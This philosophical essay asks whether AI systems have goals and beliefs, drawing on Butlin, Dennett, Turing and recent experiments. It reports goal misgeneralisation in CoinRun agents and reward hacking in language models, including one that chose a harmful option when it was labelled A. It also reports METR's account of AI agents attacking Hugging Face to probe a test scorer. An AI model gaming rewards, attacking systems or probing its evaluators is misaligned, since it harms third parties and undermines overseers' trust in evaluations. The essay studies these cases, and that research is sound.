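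Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks at various things as it explores, finds that red pellets taste good, and comes to peck whenever it is in that state. If the state had occurred regardless of whether pellets were present, pecking in response to it would not have reliably brought food, and the bird would not have learned the connection. Dretske concluded that the state comes to represent red pellets, and that the bird pecks because of what the state represents. The third condition is meant to exclude cases where the meaning makes no difference to the effect, such as a shout of "Avalanche!" that may start an avalanche only because it is loud.

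Dretske insisted on learning because otherwise too many things would count as acting. A thermostat has a state that correlates with low temperatures and turns on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must have some state that correlates with the season. Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should make this difference when evolution and design can't. Butlin admits that pointing to thermostats and plants is not a satisfying answer, but he grants Dretske the requirement.

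According to Butlin, Dretske (1993) claimed in *Can intelligence be artificial?* that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and what is artificial does not. Butlin finds this odd, since Dretske had discussed learning in neural networks in a book five years earlier. The argument seems to confuse a machine with what the machine comes to do. Engineers made the picture sorter without making the pattern of activity that goes with pandas. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to Dretske, adds that a system can have a state before the state represents anything. Engineers could therefore install states that would predictably become representations once the machine was at work.

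Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet meets them, because training preserved the link between its panda pattern and the label "panda" because the pattern correlated with pandas. AlexNet would therefore be an agent and its labels would be actions, which Butlin thinks is the wrong result.

### Credit for earlier steps

To fix this, he requires the learning to be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning how much an output contributes to reward over a whole series of steps, for instance by leading to a situation where more reward is available. On this account, a system has goals only if it learned to produce outputs because they contribute in this way.

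A common method of reinforcement learning, called temporal-difference learning, shows what such sensitivity looks like. In a simple video game, a character can pick up a key, which earns nothing, and then open a chest, which earns 10 points and ends the game. The program that controls the character keeps a value for each action, which is its current estimate of the reward to come. After each action it calculates an error:

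error = reward + discount × value of the best next action − value of the action just taken

The discount, here 0.9, makes later rewards count slightly less than immediate ones. The program then changes the action's value by the error times the learning rate, here 0.5. All values start at 0.

On the first run, picking up the key earns nothing and leads to an action whose value is still 0. The error is 0, so the key's value doesn't change. Opening the chest earns 10 and no action follows, so the error is 10 − 0 = 10, and the chest's value rises by half of that, to 5.

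On the second run, picking up the key still earns nothing, but it now leads to an action with a value of 5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the key's value rises to 2.25. A third run continues the process:

| After run | Value of picking up the key | Value of opening the chest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

With more runs, the two values approach 9 and 10. Suppose the character could instead start by taking a gem that is worth 3 points and ends the game. A program that learned only from immediate rewards would take the gem, but this one will come to prefer the key, as long as it tries the key often enough to learn where it leads.

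A sceptic can say that this arithmetic, like the single-unit network's, contains no purpose. Butlin's claim is about what explains the program's later behaviour. The program picks up the key because doing so has led to opening the chest, and this explains an output of the whole system by the effects of such outputs.

AlexNet's labels, by contrast, don't affect which photograph comes next. Even if they did, its training rule would not account for the effect, because it scores each label separately.

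Butlin also requires more than reward. Programs that learn which of several slot machines pays best get rewards, but pulling a lever doesn't change the situation they face next, so he does not generally count them as agents. He does count programs that use Monte Carlo control, a method of playing many complete games and averaging the total reward that followed each action. They don't need to record which situation each action led to, because the action's effects show up in the total.

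### A copy that behaves the same

Engineers could record what the trained game program does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. If neither system learns any further, the copy will pick up the key exactly when the original does. Butlin holds that only the original is an agent. The original picks up the key because keys had led to chests, whereas the copy does so because "pick up the key" was the correct output in its examples. The usefulness of keys explains the copy's behaviour only by explaining where the examples came from.

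An example makes this more plausible. An apprentice baker who rests the dough only because the master does isn't doing it to get lighter bread, even if the bread is just as light. If the master switched to a flour that didn't need resting, an apprentice who learned from the results would eventually stop resting the dough, while one who only imitated would continue until the master stopped.

But the comparison works because the master is still learning, and Butlin counts the original program as an agent even after engineers have frozen it. Neither program would then respond to a change in the game, so they differ only in their histories. If the engineers moved the original's weights to another computer, it would be strange to say that the program no longer had goals, although copying a file is no more sensitive to instrumental value than supervised learning is. Butlin could answer that the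 file contains the same weights that reward had stabilised, while the supervised copy has its own weights, which persisted because they matched the examples. That difference is real, but it seems a slight basis for deciding which program has goals.

Butlin's claim is easier to accept as an explanation of why the two programs came to behave as they do than as a claim about what each is aiming at now. He allows that people use "goal" in several senses, and says he isn't trying to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

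An alternative is to look at the system's present workings. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes that an agent is essentially a system that can model what would happen if it acted in various ways. The key-and-chest program is not an agent by this test, because it stores only values and has no model of what its actions lead to. A copy could be an agent if its training had given it such a model. Butlin objects to accounts based on reasoning in the moment because AlexNet and a network that plays Atari games both respond with little reasoning, yet produce their outputs for very different reasons.

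### Language models trained by reward

In 2022 Butlin denied that language models trained only to predict text are agents. When people use such a model, each word it produces becomes part of its input, so its outputs affect its later inputs. During pre-training, however, the next word comes from an existing text whatever the model predicted, so the model cannot learn to steer the text towards sentences that are easier to predict. The forum post *instrumentality makes agents agenty* similarly finds no apparent incentive for such models to develop instrumental abilities that span more than one prediction.

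According to *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), frontier models typically go through pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a reward for a correct answer to a mathematical problem. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys an extension of this training to agents that plan over many steps and interact with changing environments.

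Reward-based training of this sort seems to meet Butlin's criterion. Suppose a model gets a reward only if the final number in its answer is correct. Writing "let me check this" gets no reward itself, but it may make a correct number more likely. In one widely used method, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and training makes the steps in the better-scoring answers more probable. If answers that include a check are right more often, the model will learn to check more often. As in Monte Carlo control, the reward for the whole sequence determines how each step is reinforced, and Butlin accepts that as sufficient.

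He qualifies his verdict on chatbots, however. The lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* summarise his 2024 restatement, in which chatbots fine-tuned on human feedback count as agents, but their training concerns single prompts, not whole conversations. Such a model may choose a word for the sake of the rest of its answer, but this training would not teach it to ask a question now in order to give a better answer three turns later. Training on long tasks weakens this limit. If a model is rewarded only when a piece of software passes its tests, it has to read files, run the software and look at the error messages first, and each of these steps changes what it sees next. This task has the same structure as the example of the key and the chest, with many more intermediate steps.

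Butlin does not infer that such systems want anything. He thinks a desire must play a part in practical reasoning and come about through processes that tend to make an agent's desires fit together. He uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who is in a state that makes him turn on radios although he sees no value in doing so. This state is isolated from everything else Radioman cares about.

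### Which goal did the agent learn?

If a system has goals, they may not be the ones its makers intended. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that an agent trained on a reward function may not adopt that function as its goal. The standard demonstration is an experiment with the video game CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021).

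In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and went to the right-hand end, avoiding the obstacles as competently as before. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new circumstances but pursues something other than what its makers rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the experiment to explain how a model can acquire goals that conflict with its developers' intentions.

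The agent could have learned to head for the end wall or simply to go right, instead of pursuing the coin. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. The training method also used a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic gave its highest values to situations beside the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. So although the designers had wanted the agent to pursue the coin, the component that chose its actions favoured going right and the critic favoured the wall.

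An account based on history supports the designers. Going right persisted in training because it led to the coin, which was the only source of reward. If Butlin is right that actions are outputs selected for their contribution to reward, an agent that runs past the coin is doing badly by its own standard. Langosco and colleagues instead describe it as doing well at a different goal. The same problem arose with the frog. Their description is more useful for predicting what the agent will do on a new level, but only the historical account supports the claim that the agent has made a mistake.

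Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, so that it was not always at the right-hand end. This made the agent far better at pursuing the coin.

Langosco and colleagues also tried a maze with keys and chests, in which only opening a chest brought a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. The temporal-difference example suggests how this can happen. A step that regularly leads to reward acquires a value of its own, and a trained system may keep valuing it when it no longer leads to reward. Langosco and colleagues compare the agent to people, who care more about food and love than about maximising the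 number of their descendants, although evolution selected for reproduction.

Others use "goal" more loosely than Butlin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines the phenomenon for every kind of learning, not just reinforcement learning. Under its definition, the system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting but behave in a way that fits a different goal. By that standard, the supervised copy of the CoinRun agent would have the wrong goal, just as the original does. For Butlin, the copy would have no goal.

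Brown and Young provide newer evidence that goals of this kind can be fairly orderly. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then put the agents in mazes with two objects, trying 276 pairings 100 times each. Training had never required a preference between most of these objects. Even so, Brown and Young could give each object a single score for each agent, and in about 90 per cent of the pairings they had held back, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

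The agents' preferences also depended on their whole training. An agent that came to prefer a shape or colour in the first stage still preferred it after the second, even if the second object lacked it, and reversing the order of the stages could change the result considerably. Shape tended to matter more than colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Knowing what was rewarded is therefore not enough to predict which feature an agent will pursue. Language models are also trained in several stages, so their last reward may not determine their goals by itself, although small maze agents are only indirect evidence about language models.

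Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) report a closer counterpart of CoinRun for language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They used reinforcement learning to train models on multiple-choice mathematics questions whose correct answer was always option A, then tested them on questions with the answers shuffled. One small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A 99 per cent of the time and got 26 per cent right. When trained on shuffled answers, the same model chose A 33 per cent of the time and got 67 per cent right. The effect varied, and larger models of the same family mostly kept solving the problems.

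Some models worked out the correct number but chose A anyway. Qwen2.5-3B did this on about two thirds of the questions, according to another language model that judged the reasoning. Mishra and colleagues also gave the models a choice between a harmful option and honest work. The most susceptible model picked the harmful option 84 per cent of the time when it was labelled A, and never when it was labelled B.

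Mishra and colleagues regard this as goal misgeneralisation, but "habit" may describe it better. The CoinRun agent made whatever jumps the level required to reach the right-hand end, whereas a model can choose A in one step, without having to find a way of doing it. Their results are good evidence that a reward that is correct in every case can still train the wrong behaviour, but weaker evidence that the models acquired a wrong *goal*. Looking for a plan inside the system might help to distinguish a goal from a habit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) attempts something like this by extracting a language model's plans and its representation of its surroundings while it navigates.

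### Goals and living bodies

All of this assumes that a system without a living body can have goals, which supporters of embodied and enactive theories of mind often deny. On these theories, a mind is part of how an organism maintains itself. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama extend the organisational account of function, on which standards of functioning come from self-maintenance, from organs to habits.

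They compare a habit to a riverbed, which channels the water that carves it deeper, because practising a habit strengthens whatever makes it possible. They think a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. But when many habits depend on one another, an action can help to sustain the whole network or break it down, so it can go well or badly for the system itself.

On their account, a goal-directed system must also start an action in relation to a goal, adjust the action when something interferes, and end it suitably, by registering success and moving on, by persisting, or by giving up. The CoinRun agent adjusts to obstacles very well. It is much worse at ending actions, since in training the game stopped when the character reached the coin. When the wall let the character through, the agent carried on. A language model that runs a set of tests and stops when they pass seems to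 do better. But its weights stay the same whether or not the tests pass, so the outcome doesn't help to maintain the model or its habits.

Critics often add that a machine's goals belong to its designers, as a guided missile's target does. The CoinRun agent is a partial counterexample, because its designers didn't want it to go right when that meant running past the coin. But it doesn't follow that going right was the agent's *own* goal in the sense that Barandiaran and Rama require.

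A stronger reply is that people, such as hunger strikers, pursue goals that do nothing to keep them alive. Barandiaran and Rama can accommodate this case because they distinguish the web of habits from the metabolism that supports it, and someone may sustain a way of life at the expense of the body. But this weakens the link between goals and living bodies. A robot that never stopped learning, and whose habits strengthened one another through practice, might have standards of its own without any metabolism. Barandiaran and Rama describe the web of habits in animals as depending on the living body and contributing to it, but this does not show that only a living body could support such a web. A network with frozen weights would still fall short because practice no longer changes it.

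Other philosophers do not start from self-maintenance. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) base their account of agency on hierarchical structure and control, and note that people often see agency as a property of living systems. *Agency as a functional kind* gives an account designed to allow for artificial agents.

Infants who have found a toy several times in one place often reach there again, even after watching someone hide it somewhere else. Barandiaran and Rama, who use this as their main example, argue that the infants meet all three requirements and attribute the mistake to poor coordination between the infants' goals and their established ways of acting. The CoinRun agent also goes where the prize has always been, yet hardly anyone would say that the infant's goal is to reach for the old hiding place. The infant also looks for the toy, grasps it and plays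 with it, which makes sense only if it wants the toy. The CoinRun agent does nothing else with coins that could suggest it wants them.

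## Can beliefs and desires be attributed whatever the machine's history?

We can tell that the infant wants the toy from what else it does with toys, without knowing how it came to behave that way. On Butlin's account, by contrast, a machine has goals only if the right kind of learning produced its behaviour. Turing's practice was closer to how we treat infants. The interrogator in the imitation game reads typed answers and never learns the player's history. If good answers are enough, we can attribute beliefs and desires to a machine without appealing to biology, a conclusion Leiber would welcome.

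Harnad (2001), in *Turing Indistinguishability and the Blind Watchmaker*, gives a reason to think that biology could not help much anyway. Natural selection acts on what animals do, so it cannot distinguish a conscious animal from an unconscious one that works in exactly the same way. Any difference that Turing's test could not reveal would not affect selection either. Harnad wants evolutionary theory to explain how we got our cognitive capacities and cognitive theory to explain what we do with them. He thinks that using evolutionary theory for the second task would be like using cosmology to explain how a car runs. But his argument concerns what can affect selection, and a state's history might still help to determine what the state is about, just as a banknote's origin makes it genuine even if no shopkeeper could tell it from a perfect forgery.

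### What does the imitation game measure?

Many readers have taken Turing's test to be based on behaviourism, the view that thinking is just a capacity for suitable behaviour. Mays called Turing's criterion behaviourist in 1952. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block wrote that, on the test's conception, intelligence is a disposition to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

Proudfoot (2020) rejects this reading in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*. The score in the game depends on how often the interrogator is wrong, which is an odd thing to count if only the machine's behaviour matters. A behaviourist could have set the machine problems without deception or a human rival. She also denies that the game was meant to provide evidence about a machine's inner processes, although she and Copeland had earlier described good answers as evidence of thinking. In a 1952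 radio discussion, Turing said that once we see cause and effect at work in a brain, we no longer regard what it does as thinking, but as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work".

On Proudfoot's reading, intelligence is like colour as some philosophers understand it. A thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions, and a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator who may ask about almost anything. This fits the first version of the game, which Turing described in 1948. In it, a poor chess player plays either another poor player or someone working through written rules with pencil and paper, and may find it hard to tell which. Turing had tried something similar and reported "a definite feeling that one is pitting one's wits against something alive".

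Such feelings are easy to produce. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) discusses the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot whose users read understanding into fairly superficial cues. The paper points out that more convincing conversation might only strengthen the effect. Proudfoot's conditions give some protection, since Turing's interrogator is trying to unmask the machine and has a person to compare it with. But an average interrogator may be gullible, and on Proudfoot's reading there is no further fact for the interrogator to be wrong about.

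Turing's remarks about explanation create another difficulty. He thought that a person who discovered the rules behind a machine's behaviour would stop regarding it as intelligent, while someone else might still do so. If intelligence depended on these reactions, progress in neuroscience could make people less intelligent without changing anything they do. Proudfoot can avoid this result by specifying what the observer may know, but then much of the theory depends on that specification.

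### From impressions to predictions

Interpretationists also rely on what a system does, but they use prediction as the test instead of an interrogator's impression. They hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. We have to attribute beliefs and desires together. Carrying an umbrella is evidence that someone expects rain only if they want to stay dry, since a person who carries one as part of a costume may expect sunshine.

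When we take Dennett's intentional stance, rather than his physical or design stance, we predict a chess computer's move by asking what would be reasonable for a player who wanted to win. Turing thought that predicting a machine from its rules reduces the temptation to call it intelligent, but Dennett would say that the intentional prediction still works after we have learned the rules.

The definition of belief above doesn't mention history, yet Dennett ties the intentional stance to evolution and design, partly because we need grounds for expecting a system to be rational. In his 1971 paper he imagined travellers who find strange creatures on a distant planet. If the travellers have reason to think that natural selection has been at work there, they can expect the creatures to respond suitably to common events, and can start predicting their behaviour. The skill of the chess computer's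 designers gives us similar confidence in the computer. In both cases the history is a reason to try the intentional stance, but a traveller who tried it and found that it worked wouldn't need the history.

Dennett's other, more fundamental reason appears in a 1987 essay about a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. Someone moves it to Panama, where a local coin of the same size and weight puts it into the same internal state. Accepting that coin in New York would have been a mistake, but in Panama the machine is working correctly if its owners chose it because it accepts the coin. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so what its state means depends on what people have selected it to do. Dennett thought that human beings are in the same position, with natural selection in place of the owners. He needs evolution to supply a standard of error because he denies that human minds have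 a more basic kind of meaning of their own.

Turing, as Leiber reads him, would refuse this step, because he regards "what evolution designed us for" as a story told in terms of human purposes. He could still attribute beliefs wherever that predicts behaviour. But he would then have to determine what a state is about from behaviour alone, which he could not do for the drinks machine because it behaves the same way in both countries.

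### Swampman and the lucky network

The parties disagree more sharply about Davidson's story of Swampman. In the original version, from 1987, lightning creates Swampman as a duplicate of Davidson. Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends in English and carries on writing Davidson's articles. Davidson denied that Swampman recognises the friends, because Swampman has never met them. He also could not see how Swampman could mean anything by his words or have any thoughts.

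Millikan's theory implies something similar, because nothing in Swampman has a history of selection. An interpretationist would normally disagree. If the kettle whistles, we can predict that Swampman will go to the kitchen, just as we could have predicted it of Davidson, so on this view Swampman believes that the water is boiling. But Davidson, himself a leading interpretationist, thought that an interpreter has to know what has caused a speaker to use words in a certain way. Someone can therefore define belief through interpretation and still hold that history matters. Dennett was impatient with the example, and in 1996 he compared it to asking whether an animal identical to a shark but born to a cow would be a shark.

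The accidental picture sorter could have a counterpart among language models, a network whose random weights happen to equal those of a well-trained model. This lucky network gives a good train route from Paris to Rome when asked for one, and suggests a later train when told that the user hates early starts. The third system in the table is a normally trained model whose answers are too erratic to predict from beliefs and desires.

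| | Historical theorist | Interpretationist who ignores history |
|---|---|---|
| Swampman on the first day | No beliefs | The same beliefs as Davidson |
| The lucky network | No beliefs | The same beliefs, if any, as the trained model |
| The erratic trained model | Its states may have content | No beliefs |

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that two networks with the same weights can differ in content, and a historical theorist must accept that they can also differ in belief. Suppose we say that a network suggested the later train because it believed the user disliked early starts. On the historical view, this would be true of the trained model and false of the lucky one, even though both produced their answers by the same calculation. Swampman could at least acquire beliefs by learning from experience, but if the engineers never train the lucky network any further, it will have no beliefs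 based on learning, however many journeys it plans.

The theorist can reply, as Millikan and Neander do about function, that the theory isn't meant to match what people have in mind. The reply would be more convincing if the network's history explained something about its next answer that its present state does not.

The interpretationist must accept that a coincidence can create beliefs about Rome in something that has no connection with Rome. Suppose a distant planet has an exact duplicate of the city, with the same railway. The lucky network's answers fit both places, so its behaviour alone cannot determine that its beliefs are about our Rome rather than the duplicate. The interpretationist could say that the network is about whichever Rome its users want to reach, but then what it is about depends on the users' purposes. History also explains why the trained model is so often right, since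 its training texts came from people who knew the railways. That is a good reason to study a model's training, but it doesn't show that a model without such training lacks beliefs. A student who learned the timetable by a freak accident would still know what to say, and we would predict the student's actions in the same way.

### Searle and the observer

The philosopher John Searle disagreed with both sides. In books published in 1992 and 1995, he argued that function and computation depend on observers, but human intentionality does not. He held that we can discover that the heart pumps blood, but that we call pumping its function only because we value life. If we valued praising God with thumping noises above all else, he argued, the heart's function would be to thump, and a louder heart would be better.

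Searle made a similar argument about computers. The voltages in a chip are physical, but they count as zeros and ones only because somebody treats them as symbols. He claimed that under some assignment of symbols the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. By contrast, a thirsty person is thirsty whatever anyone else thinks. A dry lawn is thirsty only as a figure of speech. A written sentence does mean something, but its meaning comes from people. For Searle, a network's "beliefs" are like the lawn's thirst, or at best like the sentence's meaning.

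*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* accepts something like the second comparison and argues that a language model's outputs can be true or false because they have derivative meaning. Such meaning would be enough for someone who wants to rely on the answers, but it would not give the model beliefs of its own.

A good reply to the argument about the wall is that a thing runs a program only if it would also have done the right thing with different inputs. If someone had pressed a different key, WordStar would have shown a different letter, but nothing in the wall would have changed to match. Searle admitted that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, though he still held that the symbols depend on an observer. A selected-effect theorist would explain the function of hearts by their history, which doesn't depend on what anyone values. Searle could accept the history but deny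 that it amounts to a function, as other critics of natural purposes do.

His objection seems most damaging to interpretationism. If I have beliefs only because someone interprets me, then the interpreter's own beliefs require a second interpreter, and so on without end. Interpretationists can answer that a system has beliefs if an interpreter *could* predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs to it, whether or not anyone does, just as a lake can be navigable even if nobody has ever sailed on it. In a 1991 paper, Dennett accordingly described beliefs as real patterns in behaviour. Searle would still insist that each of us knows from our own case that a belief is more than a pattern, and Dennett would deny it. Experiments on networks can't settle that disagreement, because both sides would accept the same results.

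### A machine with every answer

Block objected that sensible behaviour can come from the wrong kind of source. He imagined programmers who list every sensible conversation of a certain length. When the interrogator types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the interrogator's second remark, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would talk as sensibly as its programmers, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking when they wrote the list.

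No such machine could exist. If a conversation has 20 remarks and there are 1,000 sensible possibilities for each, the machine has to store 1,000²⁰ conversations, which is 10⁶⁰. The Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Proudfoot reports that Block conceded the point. The machine's impossibility is part of her reason for limiting her account of intelligence to the actual world. She also finds an early version of the problem in the 1952 radio discussion. The mathematician Max Newman said he could take about an hour to write a routine that would find the best chess moves by analysing every variation, but it would take thousands of millions of years to run. Turing agreed that the real technical difficulty was time.

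Block can reply that an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. If intelligence is the disposition to answer sensibly, his machine has it, however large the machine would have to be. This seems right, and it gives interpretationists a reason to require that a system not get its answers by looking them up. Their account would then depend on what happens inside the machine, but still not on its history.

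For a real network, the objection suggests a test of whether the network has stored its answers or can work out new ones. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein cite a further result from the Othello research. Black has four possible opening moves, and the researchers left every game that began with one particular move out of the training data. The trained network was equally successful in games with that opening, which a table of its training games would not have covered. Another network, learning a kind of arithmetic, at first got every training example right but did badly on new ones. Only the new examples showed that it was a little like Block's machine at this stage. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, it had acquired a general method, and it later lost the parts that had memorised the answers.

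### Do language models behave consistently enough?

Even a network that works out its answers might not have beliefs and desires if its behaviour followed no stable pattern. Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models have internal states that represent the world, but they are less sure that the models have stable dispositions to act. They are worried because a small change in the wording of a prompt can lead to very different behaviour. They are not troubled that most models can only write, since a person who could act only by typing might still have plans.

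Their main evidence comes from games studied by Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder, while ChatGPT-4's offer stayed the same. This suggests that the models can take account of other players, but Goldstein and Levinstein called the evidence inconclusive in 2024 and again in the 2026 version of their paper.

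They suggest two answers to the problem of instability. Perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Or perhaps a model has one lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, and its inconsistent answers are lies that serve this goal. The second suggestion is risky, because almost any answer can be explained as a lie told for some purpose. It becomes useful if it predicts the inconsistencies, for example that a model will praise a poem to a user who likes it and criticise it to a user who doesn't.

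MacDermott and colleagues (2024) measure how strongly a system is directed at a goal by how well we can predict its choices if we assume that it pursues the goal as well as possible. A mouse that always takes the shortest way through a maze to some cheese would score highly. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so a wandering mouse seems to behave perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues largely avoid this problem by giving a score of zero when the system can't affect whether the goal is achieved. It is harder to tell whether the mouse wants cheese, any food, or this particular piece of cheese.

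The mouse's behavior often fits several descriptions, as with the frog that may represent flies or food. Researchers can tell some of these descriptions apart by putting bread in the maze, but never all of them. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. But if two researchers agree on which goals to compare, they can determine objectively which goal better predicts the mouse's behavior.

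A low score could also mean that a system is unable to reach a goal, and not that it isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared what a model achieved with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score at full ability − random score)

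In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, so two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose separate tests of how well the model measures blocks show that it could reach 17 cm, but its towers average 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.2 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.6. A model that measured badly could still score 1 by making full use of its limited ability.

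Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with three to five blocks, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. The measurements were noisy and the models were told that they could repeat them, but every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was a step towards building something than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure again, but went ahead with one measurement per block. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

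The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four of the main tasks, so the score seems to reflect something fairly stable about each model. However, it measures only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt. If training has encouraged a model to finish quickly, it may be pursuing that aim quite consistently when it skips a measurement. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how newer models would do.

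*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested how easily a model could be distracted. GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, moved through a grid towards a marked square. Reflecting or rotating the grid made no statistically significant difference to its performance. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded in all 100 runs. When the door was removed, making the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time.

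An interpretationist could say that the model wants to reach the square and also has a weak liking for keys, or that it wrongly believes the key might be useful. We can't choose between these descriptions from the moves alone. The researchers also decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, and its moves mostly fitted this map. Such evidence can help distinguish an agent that goes the wrong way according to its own map from one whose map is wrong.

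### A test of belief

The most direct test of whether attributed beliefs predict a model's behaviour is Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They gave models 500 cases in each of three fields. The question in each case was whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player was the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, or which of two ways a social science experiment would come out. For each case they asked for 16 separate responses, including a probability estimate, judgements and 13 yes-or-no decisions.

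Some of the decisions were bets. Suppose a bet gains 2 points if the player is the werewolf and loses 1 point otherwise. If the model assigns a 40 per cent probability to the player being the werewolf, it should accept, because the average gain is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points. At 30 per cent it should refuse, because it would lose 0.1 points on average. The threshold is one third. Smolin and Wilder also presented the same choice without a bet, either by stating the threshold directly or by saying that missing a werewolf was twice as bad as accusing an innocent player.

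They then tried to explain all 16 responses to a case with one hidden number between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief. In one test they estimated this number from the model's probability judgements and used it to predict the decisions. In another they estimated it from the decisions and used it to predict the probability judgements. Neither method would have worked if the model's responses had been largely unrelated.

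For the most capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure of how often they put cases in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5. Predictions for weaker models were much worse, and many of these models changed their dividing line when the same choice was presented as a bet. For the best models, the probability a model stated when asked had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all its other responses combined. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

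This is good evidence against the claim that the strongest models are too unstable for the idea of belief to be useful, but weaker evidence that they have beliefs. A spreadsheet that calculates a patient's risk and compares it with a threshold would be consistent, but few people would say it believes the patient is ill. The models did something more impressive, since a rule for predicting their decisions in two of the fields also worked in the third. Interpretationists have not said precisely how widely a number must be useful in predicting decisions before it counts as a belief. The experiment also tests belief much more than desire, because the prompt usually told the model what to value. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

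Another of their experiments bears on the suggestion that each conversation is a separate agent. They had two models reason about the same case five times, then asked for several estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Estimates that followed different reasoning still helped to predict one another, though usually less well than estimates that followed the same reasoning. A model's beliefs, if it has any, therefore seem to belong partly to the model and partly to the conversation.

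### Needed, or only convenient?

Researchers often use intentional terms for AI systems. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face seemed mainly motivated by understanding how a test's scorer worked, not by stealing the answers. This usage does little to show that the systems have beliefs or desires. Freire and colleagues point out that even an ordinary verb like "says" can make its subject sound like someone who means to say something.

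But METR's claim would be hard to replace with a list of what the agents did, because it also implies that they would have lost interest if given a full description of the scorer, and that a copy of the answers would not have satisfied them. We could replace "motivated" with the more neutral-sounding claim that the agents took whatever steps they could find that produced information about the scorer. But that would still explain the steps by what they lead to and describe the information by what it is about.

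Dennett made a similar point with a story about a Martian who can predict everything people do from physics alone. A woman answers the telephone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner, and asks him to buy some wine. A human listener predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can predict this too, but only by an enormous calculation, and is amazed that the human managed without one. Dennett concluded that the Martian had missed a real pattern, because the prediction would still have been right if the husband had taken a different route or bought the wine in another shop.

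If he is right, intentional terms pick out what the possible routes have in common. A physical description of any one route leaves this out, so the terms are not just abbreviations for such a description. A sceptic can accept this and still deny that the agents literally wanted anything, since something can fit a useful pattern without having a mind. But the sceptic must also accept that METR's choice of words affects what we should expect. If someone ran the same agents again with a full description of the scorer, and they still attacked, METR's account of their motive would probably be wrong.
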